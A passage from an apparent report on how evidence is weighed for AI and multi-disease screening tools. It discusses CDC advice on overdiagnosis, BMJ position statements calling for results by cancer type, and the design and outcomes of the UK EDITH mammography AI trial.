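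Other official US advice does mention overdiagnosis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told hospitals to reduce it, along with missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Waite and colleagues call this effectively a federal mandate, which seems too strong for guidance that sets no evidence standard for AI software. The American College of Radiology's reporting scales help doctors describe findings consistently and decide on follow-up, but they don't test whether a new detector benefits patients. Guideline panels sometimes consider estimated effects on patients. The three colonoscopy panels considered modelled cancers and deaths, but disagreed about what to conclude.

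For tests that look for many diseases at once, results for each disease matter as much as the total. LabMedica's *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests* (2026) summarises statements published in *The BMJ* in May 2026, which recommend reporting results by cancer type where feasible. The statements concern multi-cancer tests such as the one in the NHS-Galleri trial, but the same standard would suit AI models that check a CT scan for 146 conditions, because results for each condition would show which detectors to switch off.

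EDITH will provide much of the evidence for Britain's decision on mammography. The UK NSC (2023) sponsored a call for research into how AI would affect women's health, and the same national research programme funds EDITH. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to standard reading, to AI as the second reader, or to AI that decides whether one or two people read each mammogram. Its primary outcomes are the numbers of cancers detected and women recalled. The main analysis will come before researchers have counted the interval cancers. That count and the results of the next screening round will follow after more than three years. The registry entry lists no outcome for deaths from breast cancer.
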